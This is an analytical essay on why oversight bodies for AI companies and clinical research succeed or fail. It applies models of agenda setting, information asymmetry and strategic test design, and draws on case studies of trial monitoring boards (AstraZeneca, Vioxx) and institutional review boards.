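# Agenda control and information flow in AI oversight bodies

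## Two explanations of why oversight fails, and how to tell them apart

An oversight body is a committee, board, trust or single reviewer whose task is to check the conduct of another organisation or of its managers. Clinical trials, university research and company accounts have had such bodies for decades. More recently, companies that build artificial intelligence and public agencies that use it have set up ethics boards, safety committees, task forces and, at Anthropic, a trust that appoints company directors. The overseen party is whoever the body has to check, which may be a company, an agency, a research team or, for a company's board, the firm's own managers.

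Many of the AI oversight bodies have had little effect. A natural explanation is that they lacked formal power, meaning what the rules let a body decide or block, such as halting a release, refusing a study or removing a chief executive. Several were purely advisory, so the overseen party could lawfully ignore their recommendations. On this view, they would have worked if they had had a veto.

But an oversight body can have influence without formal power, or have formal power and struggle to use it. The data monitoring committees for clinical trials generally have no binding vote, yet the companies and institutes running the trials usually stop when a committee advises it. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the company's chief executive, but when it did so in November 2023, it complained that he had not been candid enough for it to do its job.

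### Three explanations and four questions

One explanation is that oversight bodies fail because they have too little formal power. The body finds a problem and objects, but the overseen party carries on. If this is the usual cause, the records of failed bodies should contain many overridden objections, and bodies with a veto should do visibly better than advisory ones. The remedy would then be to grant more vetoes.

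The rival explanation is that oversight fails earlier, because the overseen party controls both the agenda and the flow of information. Agenda control is the ability to decide which questions reach the body, in what form, when, and with which options. Information flow is what the body learns, from whom, how early, and whether it can check what it is told. When the overseen party controls both, the body may have every power it needs but never have occasion to use it. Its records should then show few objections of any kind. An investigator would find questions that arrived late or never arrived, approvals based on summaries that the overseen party wrote, and harms that journalists or regulators discovered first. In this case, a veto would help much less than an independent channel, meaning a source of information or a route to the public that does not pass through the overseen party's managers.

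A body may also have the power and the information to act but find the consequences too damaging to accept. Refusal might ruin the company, drive out its staff or end the members' own appointments. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), an analysis of political power, argues that a sanction gives its holder power only if the other side believes the holder would use it. A famous general may defy instructions if he calculates that the president lacks the will or the popular support to discipline him. In the paper's Cold War example, the United States could hardly threaten to withdraw its nuclear protection from Europe to bring General de Gaulle into line, because withdrawal would have been a disaster for the United States as well. If oversight bodies fail for this reason, their records should show members who knew about a problem and did nothing, or who acted and soon retreated.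 Neither a stronger veto nor better data would help much. Secure tenure and funding for the members might help, as might milder sanctions, which a body could use with less damage.

Four questions, put to any particular body, go some way towards separating these explanations:

1. What could it decide?
2. Who set its agenda?
3. What did it see, and from whom?
4. What happened when it disagreed?

Disagreement is the most revealing of these and the rarest. A body that objected and lost did not have enough power. If it objected without a vote and still won, its influence must have come from something else, perhaps its knowledge or the overseen party's fear of publicity.

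A lack of objections is much harder to interpret. Bachrach and Baratz explain why with the "rule of anticipated reactions", which they borrow from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that most legislators will like, Congress will pass all of them, but this doesn't show that the president controls Congress. Similarly, a committee that approves every product it sees may be a rubber stamp, or the company may drop its worst ideas before the meeting because it expects the committee to reject them. To tell which is true, one has to know what the company considered and withdrew, which outsiders seldom do.

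A simple statistical comparison of strong and weak bodies would not settle the matter either. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, surveying research on corporate boards, stress that the same circumstances shape both who sits on a board and what the board does. A company with nothing to hide may grant its board wide powers because it expects no trouble, while a company in the middle of a scandal may be forced to accept a strong board. Strong boards would look effective in the first case and like a cause of scandal in the second, even if they made no difference in either. Case histories show the order of events, though people mostly write them about failures.

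### What a veto is worth when someone else writes the proposal

The standard model of agenda control comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). It is based on American local referendums, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote on it. If anybody could propose a rival budget, majority voting would tend towards the amount that the middle voter likes best. In practice only the official, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the setter, makes a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fall-back fixed in advance by law takes effect, such as zero spending or last year's budget. Voters therefore compare the proposal only with the fall-back, not with other possible budgets.

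The same reasoning can be applied to AI testing. Suppose a company wants to release a model with 0 months of outside testing. Its oversight body prefers 6 months and considers a month too many as bad as a month too few. An old rule requires 10 months unless the company and the body agree on something else. Only the company may propose a different length, and the body may accept or reject it.

If the body rejects the proposal, it gets 10 months of testing, which is 4 more than it wants. Any proposal between 2 and 10 months is at least as good for it, so the company proposes 2 and the body accepts. (The body is indifferent at exactly 2 months, and the model assumes it accepts when indifferent. The company could avoid the tie by proposing one more day.) The body ends up with a third of the testing it wanted, even though it has a veto and nobody deceives it. If the body wrote the proposal instead,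 it would ask for 6 months, and the company would accept because the alternative is 10. In this example, changing who proposes changes the outcome by 4 months of testing, with the same veto and fall-back.

The fall-back matters as much as the veto does. Here is the same company and the same body under different rules:

| Months of testing if there is no agreement | Proposals the body would accept | Company's proposal | Outcome |
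|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | none needed | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | none needed | 3 |
| 6 | 6 only | none needed | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 | 0 |

When the fall-back is 0 months, the company already has what it wants and doesn't need to propose anything, so the body has nothing to veto. Controlling the agenda would not help the body either, because the company would decline a proposal of 6 months. The body lacks the formal power to impose a requirement. The setter model therefore does not always support the agenda explanation. Where no rule requires testing before release, the power explanation is correct.

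The bottom of the table shows that a fall-back stricter than the body itself thinks sensible makes the body weaker. At 12 months, it will accept no testing at all. Even a law under which nothing may be released without the body's consent, seemingly the strongest possible veto, gives it little power if its members regard indefinite delay as worse than a rushed release, because they will then sign almost anything the company brings them. Romer and Rosenthal saw the same danger in zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made agencies justify their spending from nothing every few years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but for programmes that legislators could not bear to see at zero, such as national defence, the threat of zero might instead help the agency get a larger budget. The cost explanation and the agenda explanation both apply here, since the company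 uses its control over proposals to exploit the members' fear of what would follow a refusal.

The model assumes a single vote whose consequences everybody knows, and a setter who knows exactly what the voters will accept. But a body that meets the same company every quarter could turn down 2 months once, suffer the 10, and get a better offer next time. A company unsure of the body's preferences would leave itself some margin. Both considerations make the real outcome less lopsided than 2 against 6. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using Oregon school districts, which could spend a certain amount without asking voters. A formula tied that amount to the district's budget in 1916, so decades later many districts had a fall-back at or near zero for reasons unrelated to current officials. If the setter model is right, those districts should spend more than otherwise similar districts with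 a generous fall-back. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal were still working on the statistics.

So far, the setter has at least submitted something. Bachrach and Baratz were more interested in matters that never come to a vote. They use "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to safe issues, through procedure or through shared beliefs about what is a proper subject for discussion. An AI company can do this without meaning to. Suppose its ethics board has a remit to review products. Research programmes and changes to the training data don't count as products, and a contract with a customer is treated as a commercial matter. No rule forbids the board from asking about any of these, but they never reach the agenda, and the minutes don't mention them. This makes the mechanism hard to confirm or refute, so it should count as an explanation in a particular case only if someone can identify the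 missing item.

### What the body knows, and who tells it

Even when the right question reaches an oversight body in time, the body's ability to act on it depends on what it knows. Company boards illustrate the normal arrangement, in which managers write the papers and directors ask questions about them. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) explains that American boards are allowed to rely on the information management provides unless there are red flags.

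*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models what follows from such an arrangement. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which often lies with whoever is informed. A principal and an agent face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose without knowing which is which. If the principal knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent knows, she approves whatever he recommends. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

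Put an oversight body in the principal's place and managers in the agent's. The body is informed 20% of the time and managers 90% of the time, independently of each other. Then:

- the body makes its own choice in 0.2, or 20%, of cases;
- managers get their choice in (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%;
- nobody knows enough to act in (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, or 8%.

The body has complete formal authority in every one of these cases, and managers decide nearly three quarters of them.

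Without the body's formal authority, managers would decide whenever they were informed, which is 90% of the time, and follow the body's suggestion in the 2% of cases where only the body is informed. The legal right to decide therefore lowers the managers' share of decisions by 18 percentage points, from 90% to 72%. Those 18 points are the cases in which both sides are informed (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), and Aghion and Tirole show that, in general, who has the authority matters only when both sides know the consequences. If the body kept its authority and were informed 40% of the time instead of 20%, managers would decide (1 − 0.4) × 0.9 = 54% of cases, a further fall of 18 points. With these numbers, doubling a poorly informed body's knowledge limits managers as much as giving it the right to decide. This comparison holds each side's knowledge fixed. In the full model, both sides choose how hard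 to investigate, and managers who expect to be overruled investigate less.

Approving projects it has not studied can be rational for the body in this example, even if it looks negligent. If the managers' favourite project is worth, on average, half as much to the body as the body's own favourite, then approving in ignorance gets the body 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.56 of the best possible result. Refusing everything it has not itself examined gets it only 0.2.

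This reasoning assumes that the managers' choice is better for the body than nothing. For a body whose job is to prevent serious harm, that may well be false. Aghion and Tirole consider this case in a footnote. If one of the managers' options would hurt the principal, and managers can produce evidence she can verify, she can withhold approval until they have ruled that option out. Her veto then gives managers a reason to provide information. This seems to be the best argument for formal power under the information theory, but it holds only if the body can check the evidence and is willing to delay approval.

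An oversight body often cannot wait. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a principal with too many matters under her authority has little time for each and loses control of them. Urgency has a similar effect, because the sooner a proposal loses its value, the less thorough an investigation is worth making. They mention directors who become involved only when the annual report arrives and can then do little except approve it. They also point out that an agent whose project the principal would dislike may gain by submitting it late, although a wise principal would treat lateness as a warning. A company that sends its safety committee four hundred pages on the eve of a launch combines overload with urgency without withholding any information.

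### Tests that the overseen party designs

So far we have assumed that an informed oversight body knows the truth. More often it knows the result of a test that the overseen party chose. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a person can gain by choosing what evidence to collect, if he must report the result honestly and his audience understands what he is doing. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30%. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, and the judge then convicts 60%.

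The same arithmetic applies to a company that seeks approval for AI models. Suppose 40% of the models it might submit are unsafe, and the body approves a model only if the risk that it is unsafe is at most 20%. With no test, the risk is 40% and the body refuses. With a perfect test it approves the safe models, 60% of the total. Now let the company choose a test that clears every safe model and also clears 37.5% of the unsafe ones. Out of every 100 models:

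- 60 are safe, and all 60 pass;
- 40 are unsafe, and 0.375 × 40 = 15 of them pass;
- so 75 pass, and the share of unsafe models among those is 15 / 75 = 20%.

The body accepts a risk of up to 20%, so it approves all 75. The company has raised its approval rate from 60% to 75% by using a worse test. It can't raise the rate further, because at least 80% of the models that pass must be safe and there are only 60 safe models (60 / 0.8 = 75).

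The body gains nothing from the chosen test. A limit of 20% means that one unsafe approval does as much harm as four safe approvals do good. If each safe approval counts as +1 and each unsafe one as −4, the test yields 60 − (15 × 4) = 0, the same as refusing everything. A perfect test would have yielded 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general form of this result. When the sender's best test leaves the receiver in any doubt, it leaves her indifferent between two actions, because if the evidence were any stronger, the sender could weaken it to win more approvals.

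A body in this position can do better by committing itself to a stricter standard than it really holds. If it commits to accepting a risk of at most 10%, for example, the company has to offer a better test. Only about 67 models (60 / 0.9) can then pass, of which about 7 are unsafe, and the body's score rises from 0 to about 33. The commitment is hard to make credible, because once a model has passed with a risk of 15%, the body would rather approve it than reject it, and the company knows this. A written rule that the members cannot waive would make it credible, so this is another case where formal power improves information.

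The example assumes that the company reports every result and that the body knows the test's error rates. Real arrangements can fall short on both counts. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* later modeled a leader who commissions an official report and, with some probability, can also replace its message with one of the leader's choosing. Readers of the report cannot tell whether this has happened. In the prosecutor's case, that probability is zero. Honest reporting is perhaps more troubling for an oversight body, because an audit of the company's truthfulness would find nothing wrong. It is more useful to ask who picked the test and whether anyone told the body how often the test passes something dangerous.

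### When more power means less information

Power and information also affect each other. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can help the principal learn more. If the principal is informed, she imposes her favourite project, which gives the agent a fraction of what he would get from his own favourite. If she is not, he gets his favourite whenever he is informed. So he gains from her being better informed only if that fraction is larger than his chance of being informed. The managers above are informed 90% of the time, so they would gain from helping the body learn more only if its favourite project were worth more than 90% as much to them as their own. Managers who disagree with the body even moderately therefore do better by keeping quiet.

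Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, applied this kind of reasoning to company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who discloses more gets better advice but also gives the board more information to monitor with. An independent board monitors more closely, so the chief executive has more reason to withhold information from it. A board friendly to management can therefore be better for shareholders, because the chief executive tells it more. Reformers who respond to each failure by making a board tougher and more independent may reduce what it learns.

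This argument carries over only partly to AI oversight, because it assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice and that disclosure is voluntary. A former minister or an experienced banker on a company board can offer useful advice. An ethics committee that can only delay a product has nothing to offer in return for information, so being friendly will not get it better information. And if a law or contract obliges managers to hand over specified data on specified dates, and somebody can check that they did, a tougher body loses much less information. Adams and Ferreira's result is therefore a reason to be wary of adding power by itself, but not of adding it together with compulsory disclosure.

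*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025), a working paper revised in August 2026, extends this line of work to chief executives who use AI. In their model, a chief executive looks for deals, assesses them, and can ask the board for help with a hard one. Asking is risky because it suggests limited ability, and the board may find a replacement. An AI system offers help privately and at almost no cost, and the better it is at solving problems, the less the chief executive tells the board. To keep the chief executive sharing information, shareholders have to choose a friendlier board, so monitoring weakens and chief executives become harder to remove. Chief executives are no better off, since firms cut their pay to match. Giving directors AI as well offsets part of the effect, but reverses it only if the AI helps directors considerably more than it helps chief executives.

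Larcker and colleagues expect the opposite. They think AI tools will let directors search and analyse company information themselves, which would narrow the gap between what managers and boards know. Their paper is an essay about practice, Ferreira and Li's is a mathematical model, and neither offers data on what boards have learned since their companies adopted AI. The disagreement depends largely on what the directors' system can read. Larcker and colleagues imagine one connected to all the company's data, though they concede that companies will have to decide which parts to keep off limits. Such a system would give directors a source of information independent of management. A system that reads only the papers management has prepared would help directors understand those papers better, but it wouldn't reveal what managers left out.

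### Oversight as a chain

The competing explanations can be put into one rough calculation. For an oversight body to stop a harmful decision, four things have to happen. The matter must reach its agenda, it must have accurate data, its members must be willing to object, and the objection must bind the overseen party. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the body stops the decision is

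0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18.

This body has nearly full formal power and fairly brave members, but it stops fewer than one harmful decision in five. Making its objections fully binding would raise the last number from 0.9 to 1 and the product to 0.20. Raising the chance of accurate data from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the product to 0.32, and the same improvement in what reaches the agenda would have the same effect.

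These numbers favour the information explanation because they were chosen to. Repairing a link multiplies the product by the ratio of the link's new value to its old one, so the weakest link offers the largest possible gain. If the body were advisory and the company heeded it one time in ten, with everything else unchanged, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02. A binding veto would multiply that by ten, while better data would less than double it. Which link is weakest has to be established for each body. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, the harmful plans that a company drops because it expects a refusal, which may be most of a formidable body's effect.

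Changing one link can also change the others. Members with solid evidence are probably more willing to object than members with only a suspicion. If Adams and Ferreira are right, a binding veto will make managers more guarded, and a small change in their behavior would be enough to cancel the benefit. In the first example, if full binding power lowers the chance of accurate data from 0.5 to 0.45, the product is 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.18, the same as before the reform.

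## Data monitoring committees: advisers who see the data first

A data monitoring committee (DMC), sometimes called a data and safety monitoring board, is a group of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors and at least one statistician. The committee advises the sponsor (the company, institute or agency responsible for the trial) on whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Research ethics boards also check trials, but they see far less of the incoming data.

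Data monitoring committees have little formal power. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes bodies whose members the sponsor generally selects, instructs and pays. In almost all cases they only advise, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. US drug regulations require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who have not given consent.

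While a trial runs, the DMC knows whether patients on the new drug are dying more often than the other patients, and the sponsor normally does not. Company boards are usually in the opposite position, knowing less than the managers they oversee. If real authority follows information, a DMC should have a good deal of authority.

### Why sponsors keep themselves in the dark

Most large drug trials assign patients at random to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Where possible, the organisers blind the trial, so that neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. Doctors who knew might look harder for side effects in one group, and patients who knew they were on the placebo might drop out.

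The sponsor has its own reasons not to look at interim results. A company that learned halfway through a trial that its drug was not preventing deaths, but seemed to shorten hospital stays, could make hospital stays the main measure and announce a success. Even an honest sponsor may have good grounds for changing a trial, such as the arrival of a rival drug, but once it has seen the interim results, outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the change. The FDA considers this kind of bias impossible to measure or correct.

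Repeated looks at the data also raise the chance of a false positive. A single test of a useless drug at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of one. If the trial instead tests at that level at five evenly spaced looks and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds, called stopping boundaries, for interim looks.

Someone still has to check the results while a trial is running, because patients may be coming to harm. In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed a formal committee to do this, arguing that people closely involved in a trial may not be objective about its results.

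### Who controls each step

| Step | Who controls it | What the sponsor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up | Everything |
| Charter | Either side drafts, both agree | Everything |
| Interim analysis | A statistician, ideally independent of the sponsor | The blank template, no results by group |
| Open report and session | The statistician and the committee, with the sponsor often present | Pooled figures on recruitment, dropouts and data quality |
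| Closed report and session | The statistician and the committee | Nothing |
| Recommendation | Committee | The advice, with as little data as possible |
| Decision | Sponsor | Whatever it needs in order to decide |

The charter largely sets the committee's agenda. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of earlier guidance, says the charter should state which questions the committee will address, which recommendations it can make, when it will meet and what data it will receive. The FDA wants the charter in place before the first interim analysis and ideally before any patient enrols. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a partnership that publishes advice on running trials, sets enrolment as the deadline.

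The sponsor usually proposes the stopping boundaries and often the report template. It therefore keeps some of the advantage of writing the proposal, but must use it before knowing what the data will show. The committee can also look beyond the agreed tables. CTTI would let it call extra meetings and request unplanned analyses without telling the sponsor, which is sensible because a request for another table of heart attacks, for example, would give the sponsor a hint about the results.

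A statistician combines the patients' outcomes with the list of who received which treatment, then presents the resulting tables to the committee, whose members don't work through the raw records themselves. This gives the statistician a lot of influence over what the committee learns. The FDA prefers a statistician from outside the sponsor who takes no part in running the trial. In 2006 it acknowledged that an outsider knows the study less well than the trial's main statistician, and said that using the main statistician had mostly worked well. But when the sponsor considers changing the trial, the main statistician sits in the meeting knowing which change would make the drug look better.

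An outside statistician isn't entirely free of pressure either, because the sponsor is still the customer. A more mundane risk is old data, so CTTI recommends that the statistician's group receive data on a regular schedule from the start of the trial, not only when a committee meeting is due. The FDA likewise warns that a committee without current data cannot ensure that a trial is still safe.

The closed report gives outcomes separately for each treatment group. Some researchers have argued that it should label the groups only A and B, to keep the committee objective. The FDA recommends that members know which group is which, because they need less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A gap between A and B that would justify stopping the trial if A were the new drug might not if A were the placebo.

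The guidance has become stricter about excluding sponsors. In 2006 the FDA advised sponsors against looking at results by group but accepted that some would. It said a sponsor with a compelling need, such as having to plan a factory, should consult the agency first, ask its questions in writing and preferably in yes-or-no form, and keep the answers from anyone managing the trial. If a sponsor let its own staff into the closed session, the FDA said, the committee should be able to meet again without them. The 2024 draft has no section on looking at results for planning purposes, and it reserves the closed session for committee members and the statistician. CTTI also recommends that members avoid most contact with the sponsor outside the open sessions.

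The draft has not replaced the older text, and in July 2026 the FDA's website still listed it as neither final nor in effect. One objection, reported by RAPS, came from the medical device industry's trade association, which said the draft did not seem to allow for trials without a control group. In such a trial, the closed report has no control group results, so the committee has to compare the results with those of patients from an earlier study.

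The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, is revising its 1998 policy on data and safety monitoring. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, the draft of November 2026 would require a monitoring plan for all clinical research NIH supports, almost two-thirds of which is not trials. NIH would have to approve the plan before any work with human subjects began. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

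### Forty deaths

Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients on a new drug and 2,000 on a placebo, all of them seriously ill. The planners expected about 1% of the patients, or 40 people, to die during the first year, and 40 have died. A committee that sees only the pooled total will find nothing unusual.

Now suppose the closed report shows that 28 of the dead were taking the drug and 12 the placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, each death would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. Then:

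- the expected number of deaths on the drug is 40 / 2 = 20;
- the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.16;
- the observed number lies (28 − 20) / 3.16 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations above the expected one (z ≈ 2.5).

A split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, would happen by chance about once in 60 trials. The 40 deaths could instead have been 12 on the drug and 28 on the placebo, in which case the drug may be saving lives. The pooled report is identical in both cases, so a committee could not tell them apart from it, whatever its expertise or formal power.

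Pooled data could reveal a problem if the planners knew very precisely how many deaths to expect, but trial patients often differ from those in earlier studies. Reading individual case reports does not help much either. The FDA gives the example of a diabetes drug: diabetics are already prone to heart attacks, so no single heart attack can be blamed on the drug, and only a comparison of the two groups would show an excess.

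A z of 2.5 would not oblige the committee to stop the trial. It will have looked at the data several times, and at many kinds of side effect, so some differences this large will arise by chance. It also has to weigh harm against benefit. But it would probably want to look at the data again soon, and it might suggest a lower dose, tighter entry criteria or a warning to participants.

The monitoring plan for the Women's Health Initiative, a large NIH-funded study of hormone therapy, set a boundary for an increase in breast cancer. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5, the monitoring board found that breast cancer had crossed that boundary and that the overall risks exceeded the benefits. It recommended stopping the trial of combined oestrogen and progestin, and NIH did so. The design worked as intended, although NIH had no product to sell and was easier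 to persuade than a drug company would have been.

### AstraZeneca's 79%

Monitoring boards faced a harder test in March 2021, when one objected to a company's press release. On Monday 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial in the United States, Chile and Peru. The trial recorded 141 cases among 32,449 participants, with twice as many people given the vaccine as the placebo, according to Griffin's *Covid-19* in the BMJ. The company added that the monitoring board had found no safety concerns.

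That night the board sent a two-page letter to the company and to federal health authorities. The announcement relied on data collected up to 17 February, although the board had seen later data. The board thought the vaccine might be between 69% and 74% effective, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AstraZeneca misrepresented COVID-19 vaccine data, oversight panel says*, and it accused the company of choosing the figure "most favorable for the study". The members could judge this because they had been seeing the full data before the company did, according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data*.

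The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that the board had alerted, then made the objection public and urged the company to work with the board on newer figures. AstraZeneca agreed the same day, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. The letter also reached the Washington Post. On Thursday the company published its primary analysis, which it had now presented to the board. The new efficacy figure was 76%, based on 190 cases (Business Wire, 2021). Protection against severe disease stayed at 100%.

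Three percentage points may seem a small matter for such a row. A rough calculation shows why the board was worried. Efficacy compares the rate of illness in the two groups, and with twice as many people vaccinated as not, the published percentages imply approximately these numbers:

- in the first analysis, 42 cases among the vaccinated and 99 on placebo, since 1 − (42 / 2) / 99 ≈ 0.79;
- in the second, 62 and 128, since 1 − (62 / 2) / 128 ≈ 0.76;
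- among the 49 additional cases, therefore, 20 and 29, which gives 1 − (20 / 2) / 29 ≈ 0.66.

The vaccine appears to have been only about two-thirds effective in the newer cases. With so few cases this could easily be chance, and rounding in the published percentages moves the estimate by several points. But a company that leaves such cases out, for whatever reason, can announce a higher efficacy figure. The trial's peer-reviewed report in September 2021 put efficacy at 74%, at the top of the board's range.

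So a body without a vote got a large company to replace its headline figure within three days. The board needed better information to do this, since nobody without access to the later cases could have known that the first figure was out of date. It isn't clear that information alone would have been enough, because the board also worked under NIH (Fortune, 2021) and AstraZeneca was about to ask the FDA for emergency authorisation based on this trial.

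### Vioxx: a board that saw the warning

The information explanation fits VIGOR less well. In this trial, which the drug company Merck ran in 1999 and 2000, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either the painkiller Vioxx or an older one, naproxen. The main aim was to find out whether Vioxx did less damage to the stomach and gut, which it did. But National Public Radio later reported that, by November 1999, the trial's safety board had seen that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen.

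The groups were nearly equal in size, so the calculation used for the forty deaths applies. The gap is (79 − 41) / √120 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations, a much stronger signal than 28 against 12. The board voted to continue the trial and meet again a month later. At that meeting, the risk on Vioxx was still about twice as high. The board again voted to continue and asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart data.

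There was a reasonable argument for continuing the trial. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation when the results came out. Merck had chosen the comparison long before the board saw any data, and a committee is not supposed to redesign a trial after looking at the results. Merck's control over the design therefore limited what even a fully informed board could conclude.

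The board was also not very independent. National Public Radio reported that its chair and his wife owned Merck shares worth about $70,000, and that he agreed to a new consulting contract with the company around the time the trial ended. A Merck statistician worked with the board and helped the chair draft its request for the heart analysis. The FDA now advises against ongoing financial relationships like these, but the first draft of its guidance dates from November 2001, after VIGOR had ended. It is impossible to say whether the money affected anyone's judgement.

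Merck then stopped counting heart problems on 10 February 2000, about a month before it stopped counting stomach and gut problems. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks after the earlier date. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left them out, so its analysis compared 17 heart attacks on Vioxx with 4 on naproxen, when the full count was 20 against 4. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005. The trial's academic authors replied that they had followed a cut-off set in advance. Even so, using an earlier cut-off for the side effect that worried the board is hard to defend as a way of informing doctors.

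VIGOR fits neither the power explanation nor the simplest version of the information explanation. No sponsor overruled the board, and the board had the data by treatment group. It saw a warning but did not recommend stopping the trial, most likely because the evidence was ambiguous and the board's independence was weak.

A later trial helps to separate the two a little. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in people with a history of bowel polyps, and in September 2004 its monitoring board recommended stopping it. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within days. The published results showed 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or similar events on Vioxx against 26 on placebo, a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations. The statistical signal was weaker than in VIGOR, but nobody could explain it by saying that the placebo protected the heart. This suggests the choice of comparison mattered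 a great deal, though by 2004 doctors had also been arguing about Vioxx and heart attacks for several years.

### What makes sponsors listen

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often sponsors reject a committee's advice. Committees send their recommendations to the sponsor in confidence, and the minutes of closed sessions normally stay confidential until the trial ends. Committees most often recommend continuing as planned, which gives the sponsor nothing to reject. Well-known cases such as those above are a poor sample because a scandal or a dramatic halt brought them to public attention.

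Sponsors also have reasons to comply that have little to do with how much the committee knows. If a committee's findings lead a sponsor to conclude that its drug is causing serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must by law report this to the FDA and to the doctors in the trial. CTTI recommends that a sponsor who rejects a committee's advice send the advice and its reasons for rejecting it to regulators and research ethics boards, which can then act themselves. The sponsor will later need the FDA to trust the trial and a journal to publish it. If patients sue, their lawyers will look for any letter in which the committee recommended stopping the trial.

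The sponsor's ignorance of the interim results adds to the pressure, because it has to look at the data to argue with its committee, and looking may spoil the trial it wants to continue. Sponsors accept this ignorance largely because of the regulator. FDA rules call for measures to minimise bias in trials that support an approval, and a company that watched its own interim results would have a less convincing case. The committee's information advantage therefore depends partly on the regulator's formal power. A company that wasn't seeking approval would have much less reason to let outsiders see its results first.

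Most committees also have only limited ways to communicate independently with anyone outside the sponsor. CTTI's model charter includes a confidentiality agreement and limits what members may disclose even after the trial is public. It treats direct contact between a committee and regulators as rare and calls for the sponsor to agree to the procedure beforehand. When the FDA wants to speak to a committee, it can ask the sponsor to arrange a meeting. The AstraZeneca trial's monitoring board could alert federal officials on the night of the press release because it already worked under one of their agencies. A committee that answered only to the company would normally have had no one outside the company to alert.

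## Research ethics boards: a veto over what researchers choose to submit

In the United States, research ethics boards are called institutional review boards (IRBs). An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and it reviews studies on human beings before they begin. Most IRBs belong to universities or hospitals, but some are independent companies that charge for each review. Congress began to require IRBs in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to watch the disease progress. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the present rules to that scandal.

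IRBs have the formal power that data monitoring committees lack. The main provision, reproduced in UNC's *§46.109* (2023), lets a board approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. Under eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, a board can also suspend or end a study that breaks its requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm. The university or hospital cannot overrule a board's refusal. The FDA's parallel rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), let the institution's officials block a study the board has approved, but not approve one it hasn't.

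Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, an IRB can demand amendments. If the IRB and the researcher cannot agree, the study does not happen, which is usually the outcome the researcher least wants. Given these powers, IRBs should rarely fail if lack of formal power were the main reason oversight bodies fail.

### What a board takes on trust

The researcher writes the study protocol, drafts the consent form and makes the first estimate of the risks. Once the study is running, the researcher reports harms and asks permission for changes. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* describes the procedures a board must have for receiving prompt reports of unexpected problems and serious breaches of the rules, but these reports depend on someone running the study noticing the problem and deciding to report it.

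The most vivid account of how this works in practice is old. For HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), inspectors from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) visited boards at six large academic health centres, sat in on meetings and gathered information from about 75 boards. Reviews of new studies at the six centres had risen by an average of 42% in five years. A typical recent meeting lasted about two and a half hours and covered:

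- 18 new studies;
- 9 expedited reviews, which a single member can carry out;
- 43 amendments to existing studies;
- 21 reports of harm.

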